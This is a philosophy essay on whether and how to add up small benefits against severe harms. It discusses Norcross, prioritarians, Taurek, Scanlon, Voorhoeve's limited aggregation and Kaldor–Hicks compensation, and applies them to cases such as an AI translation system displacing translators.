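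Utilitarians can also try to count unfairness as a harm. If being denied a chance makes B 0.1 units worse off, the outright gift adds up to only 0.9, so the toss is better. This works well enough if B feels slighted. But if B never finds out, the utilitarian must hold that unfair treatment makes someone's life worse even when they don't notice it.

The totals in Diamond's case are equal, so it shows only that fairness can matter in a tie. To test whether fairness can outweigh a higher total, suppose B would get only 0.9 units from the good. Tossing a coin then has an expected total of 0.95, compared with 1 for giving the good to A. Many people would probably still toss the coin, but most probably wouldn't if B would get only 0.1. This suggests that they care about both fair chances and the total, and will give up some of one for more of the other.

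### Headaches and speed limits

Technological progress often brings small benefits to many people and severe losses to a few, so it matters whether small benefits can add up without limit. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross says he thinks they can. Writing mainly for consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their results are, he argues that they should accept that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough but finite number of mild headaches.

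He argues for this in small steps. A great many people having mild headaches is worse than one person mildly spraining an ankle, and many people spraining their ankles is worse than one person breaking an ankle. The same reasoning applies to worse and worse injuries, up to some terrible mutilation that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. If "worse than" is transitive, meaning that when X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is also worse than Z, then enough headaches are worse than a death.

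Some critics reject one of the steps because they think some harm, most obviously death, is worse than *any* number of the next harm down. Norcross replies that it would then be worse for one person to die than for every sentient being in the universe to be severely mutilated. Critics can choose a less serious harm than death, but then they have to explain why no number of rather similar but milder injuries could outweigh it.

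Other critics reject transitivity. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels imagine a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of torture, the next contains four years of slightly milder torture, and so on until the last, which contains only a sore fingernail that lasts tens of millions of years. Each life seems worse than the one before, yet most people would prefer the last to the first. Norcross doubts that anyone can judge such lives reliably. Two years in a life of 32 million years is the same proportion as 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. His doubt is reasonable, but some steps in his own chain also involve numbers too large to imagine.

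Giving up transitivity would also make some choices impossible to get right. Norcross describes a runaway trolley whose driver can cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option would have been better.

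The chain shows at most that some number of headaches is enough, not how large that number is. Norcross picked ten billion only as an illustration, but that is already more than the number of people alive. Someone could accept his conclusion and never meet a real case where it applied.

Norcross also argues from an everyday example. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives each year, and the main drawback would be slower journeys. Few people think the government is obliged to impose one. Anyone who does faces the same question about a limit of 40 or 30, or a ban on private cars. Norcross concludes that most people already let convenience outweigh deaths.

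Norcross considers eight ways in which road deaths might be different, and rejects them all. One is that nobody can tell which victims would have lived under a lower speed limit. He responds with a case in which accidents have killed nearly everyone in New York, and the governor then drops a hydrogen bomb on the city. The governor has done something terrible to the survivors, even if nobody can ever work out who they were. Another is that the government only lets people die on the roads rather than killing them. Here Norcross imagines a man who is carrying a headache cure to the next town and passes a drowning baby. If the man hurries on to catch his train, he only lets the baby die, but that seems no more acceptable than killing someone to stop the headaches.

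Critics have a stronger argument when they deny that people accept road deaths by adding up *other people's* convenience. Each driver may accept a small risk to herself for a benefit to herself. If faster roads save her ten minutes each working day, she gains about 70 days over forty years. That is a much larger benefit than avoiding a headache, and few people object to adding up benefits within one life. Norcross replies that many victims never made this bargain, including children, pedestrians and people who die from the extra pollution. The bargain therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it probably explains much of why people find speed limits so much easier to accept than killing someone to cure headaches.

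A later argument doesn't depend on roads and uses far smaller numbers. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, suggests that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since we should expect about five of them to die. It also seems better for them to run that risk than for five million people to have moderate headaches for a day. People already accept a small risk of dying when they drive to a chemist's for painkillers. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches, and a real policy could easily affect that many people. Critics who judge risks by each person's prospects reject the first comparison, because they think it is worse for one person to face certain death than for any number of people to face a tiny chance of it.

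### Extra weight for the worse off

A sum of everyone's welfare can still give extra weight to the worse off. Prioritarians do this by replacing the total w₁ + w₂ + … with f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …, where each w is one person's welfare and f is a concave function, meaning it rises with welfare but more and more slowly. For example, f(w) could be the square root of w, or −1/w, which gives far more priority to people with very little welfare.

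The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a family with one healthy child and one who has a painful disability. The disabled child would get better treatment in the city, while the healthy child would be much happier in a suburb. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, puts figures on the choice, though he warns that they suggest more precision than there could be. The sums come out as follows:

| | Healthy child | Disabled child | Sum of welfare | Sum of √w | Sum of −1/w |
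|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 | 7.63 | −0.1500 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 | 8.00 | −0.1511 |

A utilitarian would choose the suburb, and so would a prioritarian who used square roots. A prioritarian who used −1/w would find the city very slightly better. So the decision depends on how much priority the worse off get, and prioritarians disagree about that. Norcross's headaches are also a problem for prioritarians. They still add up gains and losses, so enough small benefits to well-off people can outweigh a severe loss to someone badly off.

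In *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Michael Otsuka objects that prioritarians neglect two kinds of justification. One is prudential, which is that an option is a good bet for the person it affects. Suppose Nagel's case involved only one child, with an even chance of turning out healthy or disabled. The suburb would offer her a welfare of 25 or 9, an average of 17, and the city 20 or 10, an average of 15. If average welfare is the right guide to what is good for her, her parents should choose the suburb. But a prioritarian who averages −1/w gets −0.0756 for the suburb and −0.0750 for the city, and so chooses the city. Parents of two children could tell the healthy one that her sibling needed the city more, but these parents would be giving their only child a worse prospect without benefiting anyone else.

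Otsuka also objects that prioritarians are insensitive to people's competing claims. Suppose two children share a single risk, so that either both will be healthy or both will be disabled. The prioritarian's figures are still −0.1511 for the suburb and −0.1500 for the city, as in Nagel's original case. Yet neither child could end up worse off than the other, so neither could complain that the parents had favoured a sibling. Otsuka thinks this should affect the decision.

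A prioritarian could respond by calculating each child's average welfare before applying the extra weight. This favours the suburb both for the only child and for the two who share a risk. But suppose the parents know that exactly one of their two children will be disabled, but not which one. Each child's average is still 17 in the suburb and 15 in the city, so this version also favours the suburb in this case, even though one child is certain to end up badly off while the other is better off.

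Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, conclude that egalitarians, who care about how people fare compared with one another, do better at respecting both the unity of each life and the separateness of persons than prioritarians, who give priority to the worse off. Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, replies that giving priority to the worse off is a response to that separateness. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could*, discusses a case from Otsuka in which prioritarians can explain why one outcome seems better than another, but egalitarians apparently can't.

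Prioritarians could also deny that average welfare is the right guide for the only child. Perhaps her parents should be cautious for her own sake, in which case the city might be the better prospect for her. This would answer the prudential objection. But the concave curve would then describe what is good for the child herself rather than a moral priority for the badly off, so the prioritarian would be adding up utilities as Harsanyi recommended.

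## The case for answering to each person separately

A student who gives up her evenings for a year to qualify as a nurse gets the benefit herself, so she has chosen well if the benefit is larger than the loss. Someone who decides for a whole society by adding up gains and losses reasons in a similar way, except that the gains may go to other people. The separateness of persons is the fact that each person lives only one life, so someone else's gain does not compensate them for their own loss. Critics of utilitarianism think this is a reason to justify a choice to each person it affects, and not just to point to the total.

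### Society is not a person

John Rawls gave this objection its best-known form in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this way of choosing to a whole society, as if its members were stages of a single life. *One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) traces the worry to the moral philosopher Richard Price. In 1758, Price compared giving one being more enjoyment than suffering with making many people miserable so that a greater number could be happy. He found the second shocking, but could not see how anyone who cared only about total happiness could tell the two apart.

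Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that can make a sacrifice and get something better in return. There are only individual people, and using one of them for the good of society benefits the others. The person used "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice", and his is the only life he has.

Utilitarians can agree that society is not a person. Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities starts from the preferences of separate people and does not require a collective mind. But it does assume that society's preferences should obey the same theory of rational choice as one person's, which is close to what Rawls objected to. So Rawls's objection has some force against Harsanyi, but much less against someone who adds up welfare because she thinks each person's welfare matters equally.

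Nozick's point also rules out too much if it means that nobody should ever bear a loss for someone else's benefit. It would rule out taxing the rich to vaccinate poor children, because the rich get no benefit that outweighs what they pay. As Steuwer notes, critics have complained that a morality built on this idea would never require even a small sacrifice for others.

Rawls and Nozick disagreed about such taxes, though both appealed to the separateness of persons. Rawls defended a good deal of redistribution and Nozick very little. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* attributes the disagreement to their different views of what is morally important about being a person, and argues that separateness fits Nozick's politics better. Either way, the fact that people lead separate lives cannot alone settle how much we may ask of them.

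Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, thinks the separateness of persons raises the question of when to aggregate, or add up, gains and losses across people, but does not answer it. He defends doing so in some cases but not others. Hirose (2013), in *Aggregation and the Separateness of Persons*, argues that none of several interpretations of separateness justifies rejecting aggregation. Anyone who wants to limit aggregation therefore needs a further argument about what we owe to the person who loses.

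### What a total can settle

In *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, Norcross (2008) distinguishes two objections to adding up welfare. The first is that sums of welfare have no value, so five deaths are no worse than one. The second is that five deaths are worse, but that this doesn't settle what we may do.

Two cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot show the difference. In the first, a rescuer can save either five people who are drowning or one person somewhere else. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. A person can think five deaths are worse than one in both cases and still think it wrong to drive over the trapped person.

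Norcross argues that it is untenable to deny that sums have value. He thinks the more modest denial depends on distinctions that nearly all consequentialists already reject, such as the one between killing and letting die, so the separateness of persons poses no special threat to them. He may be right about where the two camps disagree. But consequentialists' rejection of a distinction doesn't show that it is unimportant, and some limits on adding up don't depend on the distinction between killing and letting die, since they apply even when the only question is whom to rescue.

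### Taurek's coin

The philosopher John Taurek came close to denying that sums have value at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he imagines owning a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone an even chance of surviving, and he would do the same if the choice were between David and fifty people.

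Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David, who would wrong nobody by keeping it. If the others told him that five deaths would be worse than one, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and theirs would be worse for them. None of the five could reasonably expect David to die for their sake alone, and Taurek doesn't see how the five together could have a reason that none of them has individually. He argues that if David may save himself, anyone else who has the drug may choose the outcome that is best for David. So nobody has a duty to save the five unless they have a special obligation to do so, such as a contract.

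Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission is to favour *himself*. Suppose a man can save either his own arm or a stranger's life. Even if he may save his arm, it doesn't follow that a bystander, who could save either without losing anything herself, may save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts that she may. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed both that we may put ourselves first and that everyone else may put us first too.

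Taurek also has an argument that doesn't depend on what David may do. If fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five rather than one, because the five would be worth five times as much to him. But he cares about people's losses because of what those losses mean to the people who suffer them. If five people die, nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. In the same way, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine.

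Parfit answers that nobody thinks many people's minor headaches add up to one person's migraine. A person might reasonably decide that fifty headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, because she would suffer more in total. If fifty people had one such headache each, there would be about as much suffering, spread across different lives. Parfit compares Taurek with C. S. Lewis, who wrote that a million fellow sufferers add no more pain because no one feels the sum. He asks why Lewis didn't also require the sum to be felt at a single moment. A long illness would then involve no more suffering than its worst second.

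This is a strong reply to the claim that sums of suffering make no sense. Taurek can still say that such sums make sense but don't matter morally. He would then have to accept that a million people each losing an arm is no worse than one person losing an arm, which very few people believe.

Taurek's treatment of public rescues is more persuasive. Suppose a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful in the south, and there is only one Coast Guard ship. It seems outrageous for the captain to toss a coin. Taurek suggests that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the islanders share the ship and would have agreed beforehand to use it for the larger group. None of them knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, so this policy gave each person the best chance of rescue. The captain can justify the choice even to those left behind, without telling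 them that their deaths matter less.

But this works only if people face similar prospects. As Taurek points out, if a minority has always lived in the south, they know the policy will favour their neighbours, and they could fairly ask for something in return. The same is true of a new technology when it is clear who will lose their jobs.

### The man in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to justify choices to individuals without tossing coins. Its central formula, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is roughly that an act is wrong if it breaks general principles of behaviour that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the formula in full.

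To apply this, we take a possible principle and ask how it would burden each person who has to live with it. We then compare the strongest individual objection to it with the strongest individual objection to each alternative. People can object only on their own behalf, so a commuter whose train is five minutes late cannot add the other passengers' delays to her complaint.

In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station that is showing a World Cup match to millions of people. He will be in agony for the next hour unless the station interrupts the broadcast to free him. If Jones's hour is 100,000 times as bad as one viewer's interruption, a utilitarian should leave him there once the audience is larger than 100,000. Scanlon would free him however many people are watching. Jones can reasonably reject a principle that leaves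 him in agony, because no viewer would lose anything comparable under a principle that frees him.

Most people agree about Jones, but perhaps not for Scanlon's reason. Parfit had already suggested that we make judgements like this because we give priority to whoever would be worst off. He tests this explanation by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind, or many blind people from getting arthritis. Blindness is the greater harm, but anyone we fail to help will be both blind and arthritic, so the one person would be no worse off than each of the others. If it now seems better to help the many, we may have judged Jones's case by how badly off he was, rather than by refusing to add up harms to different people.

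Prioritarians could take this as support for their view, but their view still implies that a large enough audience would outweigh Jones. Holding that *no* audience is large enough requires some limit on adding up different people's interests.

Contractualists also have trouble when the numbers clearly should count. Politika describes a yacht owner who can reach only one of two small islands before the tide covers them, with one person on the first and two on the second. All three have equally strong claims, so comparing them one at a time produces a tie. Scanlon argues that the claim of the person on the first island balances the claim of one person on the second, and that the remaining person could then object if her presence made no difference to the rescuer's choice. Taurek could reply that a coin toss takes account of her by giving her the same chance as everyone else. Scanlon's answer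 is more attractive, though it lets the number of people affect the decision.

Scanlon went further when he allowed numbers to count between harms that are unequal but close. In a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), he says that a lesser harm may be serious enough to be morally "relevant" to a greater one, in which case we should consider how many people would suffer each. Tomlin notes that this is hard to fit into a theory in which people may object only on their own behalf. Scanlon himself has become less confident. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he says his two contributions to the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to others "may well have been mistakes". One of them was to build a specific theory on that idea.

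### Adding up only the relevant claims

The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve gave the idea of relevance a more exact form, which doesn't depend on contractualism. He called it Aggregate Relevant Claims and first set it out in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014). It is the clearest version of limited aggregation, and it works as follows:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
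2. Claims compete if we cannot satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off they would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is "strong enough" to be relevant. We imagine ourselves in the position of the person with the weaker claim, caring about our own interests as much as morality allows. If we could then permissibly satisfy our own claim instead of a stranger's stronger one, our claim is relevant.

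Suppose someone has enough medicine either to save himself from paraplegia or to cure a stranger's fatal illness. Voorhoeve thinks this person may save himself, though it would be admirable to save the stranger. Paraplegia is therefore relevant to death, and preventing enough cases of it can take priority over saving a life. But nobody may cure his own headache and leave a stranger to die, so headaches are not relevant to death, and no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

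Parfit's reply to Taurek doesn't work directly against Voorhoeve, though both Taurek and Voorhoeve rely on what people may do for themselves. Taurek inferred that third parties may favour whoever they like. Voorhoeve uses this permission only to decide which claims count, and the third party must then weigh those claims impartially. One could still ask why a permission to be selfish should matter to a health official. Voorhoeve answers that when nobody could decently put their own claim first, everyone's point of view supports the same choice, and that an official who overrides it has departed too far from considering people one at a time.

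An invented case shows how this differs from the other methods. Suppose a hospital can do only one of three things. It can save one person's life, save six people from losing an arm, or prevent ten million mild headaches. The figures for strength are arbitrary:

| Option | People helped | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Prevent the loss of an arm | 6 | 20 | 120 |
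| Prevent headaches | 10,000,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |

A hospital that adds up all the claims will prevent the headaches, while one that compares claims one at a time will prevent the death, because that claim, at 100, is the strongest. On Voorhoeve's view, the headaches don't count, and if losing an arm is relevant to death, the hospital should save the six arms.

But it isn't obvious that losing an arm is serious enough to be weighed against a death. Taurek thought nobody has to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, while others think people ought to. If the others are right, lost arms don't count against a death either, and the hospital should prevent the death even if it could save a thousand arms instead. So the right decision can depend on how selfish someone may be, which is hard to settle.

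Many people share the pattern of judgements that Voorhoeve wants to explain. He reports a 2015 online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophers' mailing list. About 64 per cent thought that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could take priority over saving a life, but that preventing headaches never could. In both cases, 31 per cent would save the life, and only 4 per cent thought that preventing enough of either harm could take priority over saving the life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample was probably unrepresentative even of philosophers.

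The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that real health systems spend money on minor ailments while people are dying, and hardly anybody protests. Voorhoeve replies that minor ailments sometimes turn into serious ones, as when a cold leads to a lung infection. People may also be willing to pay more for a system that treats their small complaints, in which case the treatment takes nothing from the dying. When the two directly conflicted in Oregon in 1990, the public was outraged. Officials planning the state's Medicaid programme, which serves the poor, had ranked capping teeth above treating potentially fatal appendicitis because it was more cost-effective. Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion for the dying, not to any theory about claims. He may well be right, but the outrage is still some evidence that people don't think small benefits add up without limit.

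Limited aggregation also offers a reply to Norcross's chain from headaches to death. Each harm in the chain may be relevant to the next one up, so enough of the milder harm can outweigh the more serious one at every step. Headaches can still be irrelevant to death, just as each runner in a line may be nearly as fast as the one ahead although the last is far slower than the first. This reply runs into difficulty when harms from different parts of the chain compete at the same time.

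### When a claim depends on who else is there

Voorhoeve discusses a case in which we can save one person from death, a thousand people from paraplegia, or a billion people from losing a finger. Suppose that losing a finger is relevant when weighed against paraplegia but not against death. Suppose also that the thousand cases of paraplegia outweigh the death, and that the billion lost fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia. If we can help only the thousand or the billion, we should save the fingers. If we can also save the dying person, the fingers become irrelevant, and we should prevent the paraplegia.

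The dying person gets nothing out of this. Norcross, Parfit and the philosopher John Halstead have all objected that a choice between two options should not depend on a third that we won't choose. It also seems odd to go to some trouble to find out whether we could save the dying person when we know we won't save him either way. And it is unclear why caring about what is at stake for him should lead us to help the paraplegics instead.

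Voorhoeve replies with the example of a woman who has a spare room. She could take in an asylum seeker for a few months but isn't obliged to, and she prefers to live alone. Then an old friend she has promised to put up asks to stay. She may not break the promise just to keep her privacy, but she may break it to house the asylum seeker. So once the friend has asked, she may no longer live alone, even if she is going to turn him down anyway. If she can't remember whether he asked, she should look for his email. Voorhoeve thinks the dying person's claim works like the promise. It rules out saving fingers, because that would be disrespectful to him, but not preventing paraplegia.

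The example shows that an option we don't choose can sometimes make a moral difference, which answers the charge that this is simply irrational. It is less clear that it makes the right difference here. A billion people each lose a finger because of a man who dies anyway, and they might reasonably object that he gained nothing by it.

A related complaint is that these choices form a cycle. If we compare the options two at a time, we should prevent the paraplegia rather than the death, save the fingers rather than prevent the paraplegia, and prevent the death rather than save the fingers. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this cycle creates problems that Voorhoeve has not solved.

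Tomlin is less worried by this circularity. He thinks it would be a serious matter to say that one outcome is better than a second, the second better than a third, and the third better than the first. But he thinks that what we ought to *choose* can go in a circle even for a utilitarian. Suppose three candidates compete for a prize, and everyone else would be happiest if A won, then B, then C, but C would be so miserable about losing to A in particular that this outweighs the others' preference. A utilitarian should then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

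Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. He supposes that severe impairments can count against a death, that mild impairments can count against severe ones but not against a death, and that ten cases of either impairment outweigh one case of the next worse harm. If we can save either one dying person or ten people with severe impairments, we should save the ten. Suppose we then add ten people with mild impairments to each side. The additions are identical, so they shouldn't change the choice. But the mild claims on the dying person's side count because they compete with severe impairments, while those on the other side don't because they compete with a death. If the original choice was close, the additions could reverse it.

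One might instead compare every claim with the strongest claim on either side. The mild impairments then count for neither side, which deals with that case. But suppose we could save either 200 people from mild impairments or 15 from severe ones. On Tomlin's figures, we should help the 200. If a dying person joins the 200, the mild impairments no longer count, and the 15 severe impairments outweigh the one death. Adding someone with a very strong claim to the group would therefore make the group lose.

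These results are harder to defend than the case of the fingers, because there are only two options and nobody has made a promise. Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends limited aggregation in response to Tomlin. Kelleher's *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation* (2014) had already defended the idea of relevance against earlier critics. A defender could also cancel equal claims on the two sides before testing the rest. Adding the mild impairments would then leave the first choice unchanged, but this method would not help the 200, because nobody on the other side has a claim equal to theirs.

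The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell goes further in *Separate people have independent value* (2025), arguing that only people who add up everyone's welfare give proper respect to the separateness of persons. He admits that a utilitarian could go wrong by caring only about the total, and treating the choice between two lives like the choice between a $20 bill and two tens. But a better utilitarian would want each person to flourish for that person's own sake. She would feel torn between the two lives and regret losing whichever one she could not save. She would also want more people to survive rather than fewer, because she has a separate desire for each person's good.

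Chappell contrasts her with someone who cares only that the worst-off person be less badly off. Such a person stops caring about one victim's suffering as soon as he finds another who is suffering more. This is a good objection to giving absolute priority to the worst off, and to Taurek's view that five deaths are no worse than one. It applies less easily to limited aggregation, which does count each additional person with a relevant claim. But limited aggregation can still disregard one person's claim because of who else needs help, and Chappell would say that this fails to value people independently.

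A defender can reply that we can care about someone without acting on her claim. We can be sorry about every headache and still refuse to let a man die to prevent them, because we couldn't justify that to him. Chappell makes a good case that respect for separate persons doesn't require us to stop adding up different people's interests, but he does less to show that the dying man should accept the total as a reason for letting him die.

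### A technology that helps billions and ruins a few

Suppose a free AI translation system saves three billion people ten minutes a week, but 20,000 translators lose the trade they spent decades learning. Adding up everyone's gains and losses very probably favours the system, while comparing individual claims one at a time favours the translators.

Limited aggregation is less predictable than it looks. Ten minutes a week comes to about 350 hours over forty years, and each user can count the whole total, just as drivers can count all the time they save on faster roads. Under Voorhoeve's test, the users' claims are relevant if a person would not be obliged to give up that much of her own time to save a stranger's career. Most people would probably call this generous but not obligatory, in which case three billion users' claims easily outweigh the translators'. But if the system caused 20 deaths,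 the users' claims might well not be relevant, since 350 hours spread over forty years does not seem too much to ask of someone to save a stranger's life.

An average can also hide large benefits. Most users might save a few minutes, while some patients might survive because they could explain their symptoms to a foreign doctor for the first time. Those patients would have claims as strong as anyone's, just as the few people whose colds would lead to a dangerous infection have strong claims to treatment. One therefore has to know how the benefits are distributed before calling them mild.

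It also matters whether we judge technologies one at a time. In a 2003 paper, Parfit imagined a community of about a million people that repeatedly chooses between giving one person another year of life and giving everyone else another minute. In any single choice, the year seems to matter more. But if the community makes this choice once for each member, always picking the year gives everyone one more year, while always picking the minutes gives everyone nearly a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. So a society that blocked every small improvement for the sake of whoever would lose most could leave everyone worse off, including the people it meant to protect.

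Someone who answers to each person separately can accept this, because over the whole series each person has more to gain from the minutes. But the reply works only if the gains and losses even out. It offers little to a sixty-year-old translator who has already lost her career and may not live to enjoy the later improvements.

Voorhoeve also limits his argument to public help with naturally occurring harms, in cases where the results are certain. A company that puts translators out of work causes a loss rather than failing to prevent one, and if there are side constraints on causing harm, it may need a better justification than a rescuer would. His argument leaves open how strong someone's claim is when she faces only a small risk of ruin.

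The company could also compensate the translators. If each user contributed one dollar, every translator would receive $150,000. A translator who received nothing would have a serious complaint, much stronger than a user's complaint about losing a dollar. A contractualist could therefore reject a principle that allowed the company to release the system without compensating the translators, even if she accepted one that allowed release with compensation.

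## The case for progress within rights and with compensation

Paying the translators is an example of the fourth position, which allows progress only if it respects people's rights and compensates those who lose from it. Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such rights, and the economist Tyler Cowen has argued for combining rights with growth. Neither would compensate everyone who loses, so the compensation requirement needs a separate defence.

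### Rights as side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick treated rights as side constraints, which limit how we may pursue any goal, including the goal of preventing other people's rights violations. Suppose a rioting mob will kill several people unless the police frame an innocent man and punish him. If respect for rights were simply a goal, like reducing poverty, the police should frame him, because that would minimize violations. A side constraint forbids this, even if more people die as a result. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether we may cross such a constraint to avert "catastrophic moral horror".

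Nozick's constraints mainly rule out force, theft and fraud. If a handloom weaver's customers switch to cheaper factory cloth, nobody has taken anything she owned, so on his view she has no complaint against the factory, even if she ends up destitute. He also thought that taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour, and would have objected to making the factory's owner support her. Anyone who wants both strict rights and compulsory compensation for lost trades has to accept weaker property rights than his.

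Nozick thought payment mattered when someone crosses another person's boundary. He asked why we shouldn't allow all such crossings, so long as the victim gets full compensation. One of his answers is that whoever crosses the boundary would keep all the gains left after compensation. Suppose a film company would gain $10,000 by using a farmer's field, and the farmer would lose $1,000. If the company has to ask first, the two will settle on a price between those amounts. If it may use the field and pay for the damage later, the farmer gets $1,000 and the company keeps the remaining $9,000. Another answer is that people would live in fear if anyone could break their arms for a fee, and nobody would compensate those who worried but never got hurt.

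### Growth within rights

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen argues that a society should aim for the highest rate of economic growth it can sustain, provided it respects a small number of nearly absolute human rights. He measures growth by what he calls Wealth Plus, which is roughly national output plus the value of leisure, unpaid household work and the environment, so a country couldn't raise it for long by exhausting its workers or ruining its soil.

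Cowen's case depends on compounding. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about 7.2 times as large after a century, compared with 2.7 times at 1 per cent. He calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have been no richer than Mexicans were.

Differences this large would also settle many disputes about how to weigh people's interests. When a choice makes some people slightly richer and others slightly poorer, our judgment of it depends a lot on whether we add up the gains and losses. But if one path eventually makes a society several times richer than another, nearly everyone living then will be better off on the richer path, and most ways of weighing will favour it. The paths take decades to diverge this far, though, which is too long to help someone like the sixty-year-old translator.

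Cowen values growth very highly, but he thinks even one person's rights can stand in its way, partly because of uncertainty. Nobody can predict the effects of violating a right a century ahead, whereas the wrong to the victim is certain. Berlin gave a similar warning about inflicting suffering for a promised happiness. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises great benefits from an atrocity. It also casts some doubt on the distant benefits of growth, although growth at least has two centuries of evidence behind it.

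Cowen favours redistribution mainly where it supports growth or keeps a society stable, so he would compensate the translators only if paying them served those ends. Contractualists think the translators should be paid because they could reasonably object to going without compensation.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly anyone could object to such a change, but very few real policies qualify, because almost any reform hurts somebody. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, most twentieth-century economists had also given up on measuring utility and comparing it between people. This left them with no obvious way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

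In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way around this. A change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the people who gain from it *could* fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports to Britain. Repeal made bread cheaper and landowners poorer. Kaldor thought an economist could recommend it just by showing that the rest of the country would still gain after fully compensating the landowners. Whether the landowners should actually be compensated was, in his view, "a political question".

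The policy for a hundred people, for example, passes this test whether or not the 99 pay the one who loses. Amartya Sen asked why the mere possibility of payment should make a change an improvement. If the winners do pay, the change is a Pareto improvement and we don't need the Kaldor–Hicks test to justify it. If they don't, the possibility of payment doesn't help the loser.

The test can also conflict with rights. *CBA Generalized* points out that any theft passes if the thief is rich enough. Suppose a billionaire steals a violin that he would have paid $50,000 for and its owner would have sold for $10,000. He could compensate the owner and still be better off, so the theft counts as an improvement. A side constraint against theft rules this out without any calculation.

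Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. Suppose Adam values an apple at 2 and a pear at 1, while Eve values an apple at 1 and a pear at 2. Under one policy, Eve owns everything, which is 10 apples and 4 pears. Under another, Adam owns everything, which is 4 apples and 10 pears. If society switches from the first policy to the second, Adam could give Eve 9 pears, which are worth 18 to her, exactly what she had before. He would still have 4 apples and a pear, so the switch passes. Switching back also passes, because Eve could give Adam 9 apples, which are worth 18 to him, and keep the rest.

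Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the compensation test and its reversal fails. Actual payment also solves the problem in this example. Once Adam has handed over the 9 pears, Eve would gain nothing by going back, and Adam would lose.

### Whether the gains even out

Defenders of the Kaldor–Hicks test can reply that gains and losses may even out over a series of choices, as they did in Parfit's example of the minutes and years. This is a better reply than insisting that potential compensation is enough. If governments always choose policies whose total benefits exceed their costs, everyone may be better off in the long run, even if nobody arranges compensation. DeMartino, in *Harming Irreparably*, calls this the Paretian defence, because nobody is supposed to lose over the whole series.

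The economist Deirdre McCloskey asks whether you would rather be born into a society that forbade every innovation that hurt anyone, and so stayed at $3 a day, or one that allowed innovation and reached $137 a day, perhaps with a safety net like Norway's. Most people would choose the richer society. But her question omits a third option, which is to allow the innovation and compensate the people it hurts. A safety net like Norway's already does this in part.

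DeMartino argues that the reply works only if no single loss is so large that it keeps someone from benefiting from later policies, a condition the economist Mitchell Polinsky acknowledged in 1972. Losses must also fall more or less at random. If the hundred-person policy ran a hundred times and a fair lottery picked the loser each time, each person would have about a 98 per cent chance of gaining overall. But if the same person lost every time, she would lose 5,000 units in total, while everyone else would gain 200 each.

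Real losses are rarely this random. A town that loses its factory also loses shops and tax revenue. Its people then have less money to retrain or move when the next change comes, so they may be the most likely to lose again.

Money may also be a poor remedy. DeMartino objects that the defence treats every harm as a loss of goods that some other good can replace. When a government moves a village to build a dam, it can give each family a better house, but it can't so easily replace their neighbours or their standing among them. He thinks some of these harms call for an apology or public recognition, and that others are beyond repair, as death is. Villagers might still accept the money, but an official who has calculated only the value of the houses hasn't counted everything they would lose.

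### Engels' pause

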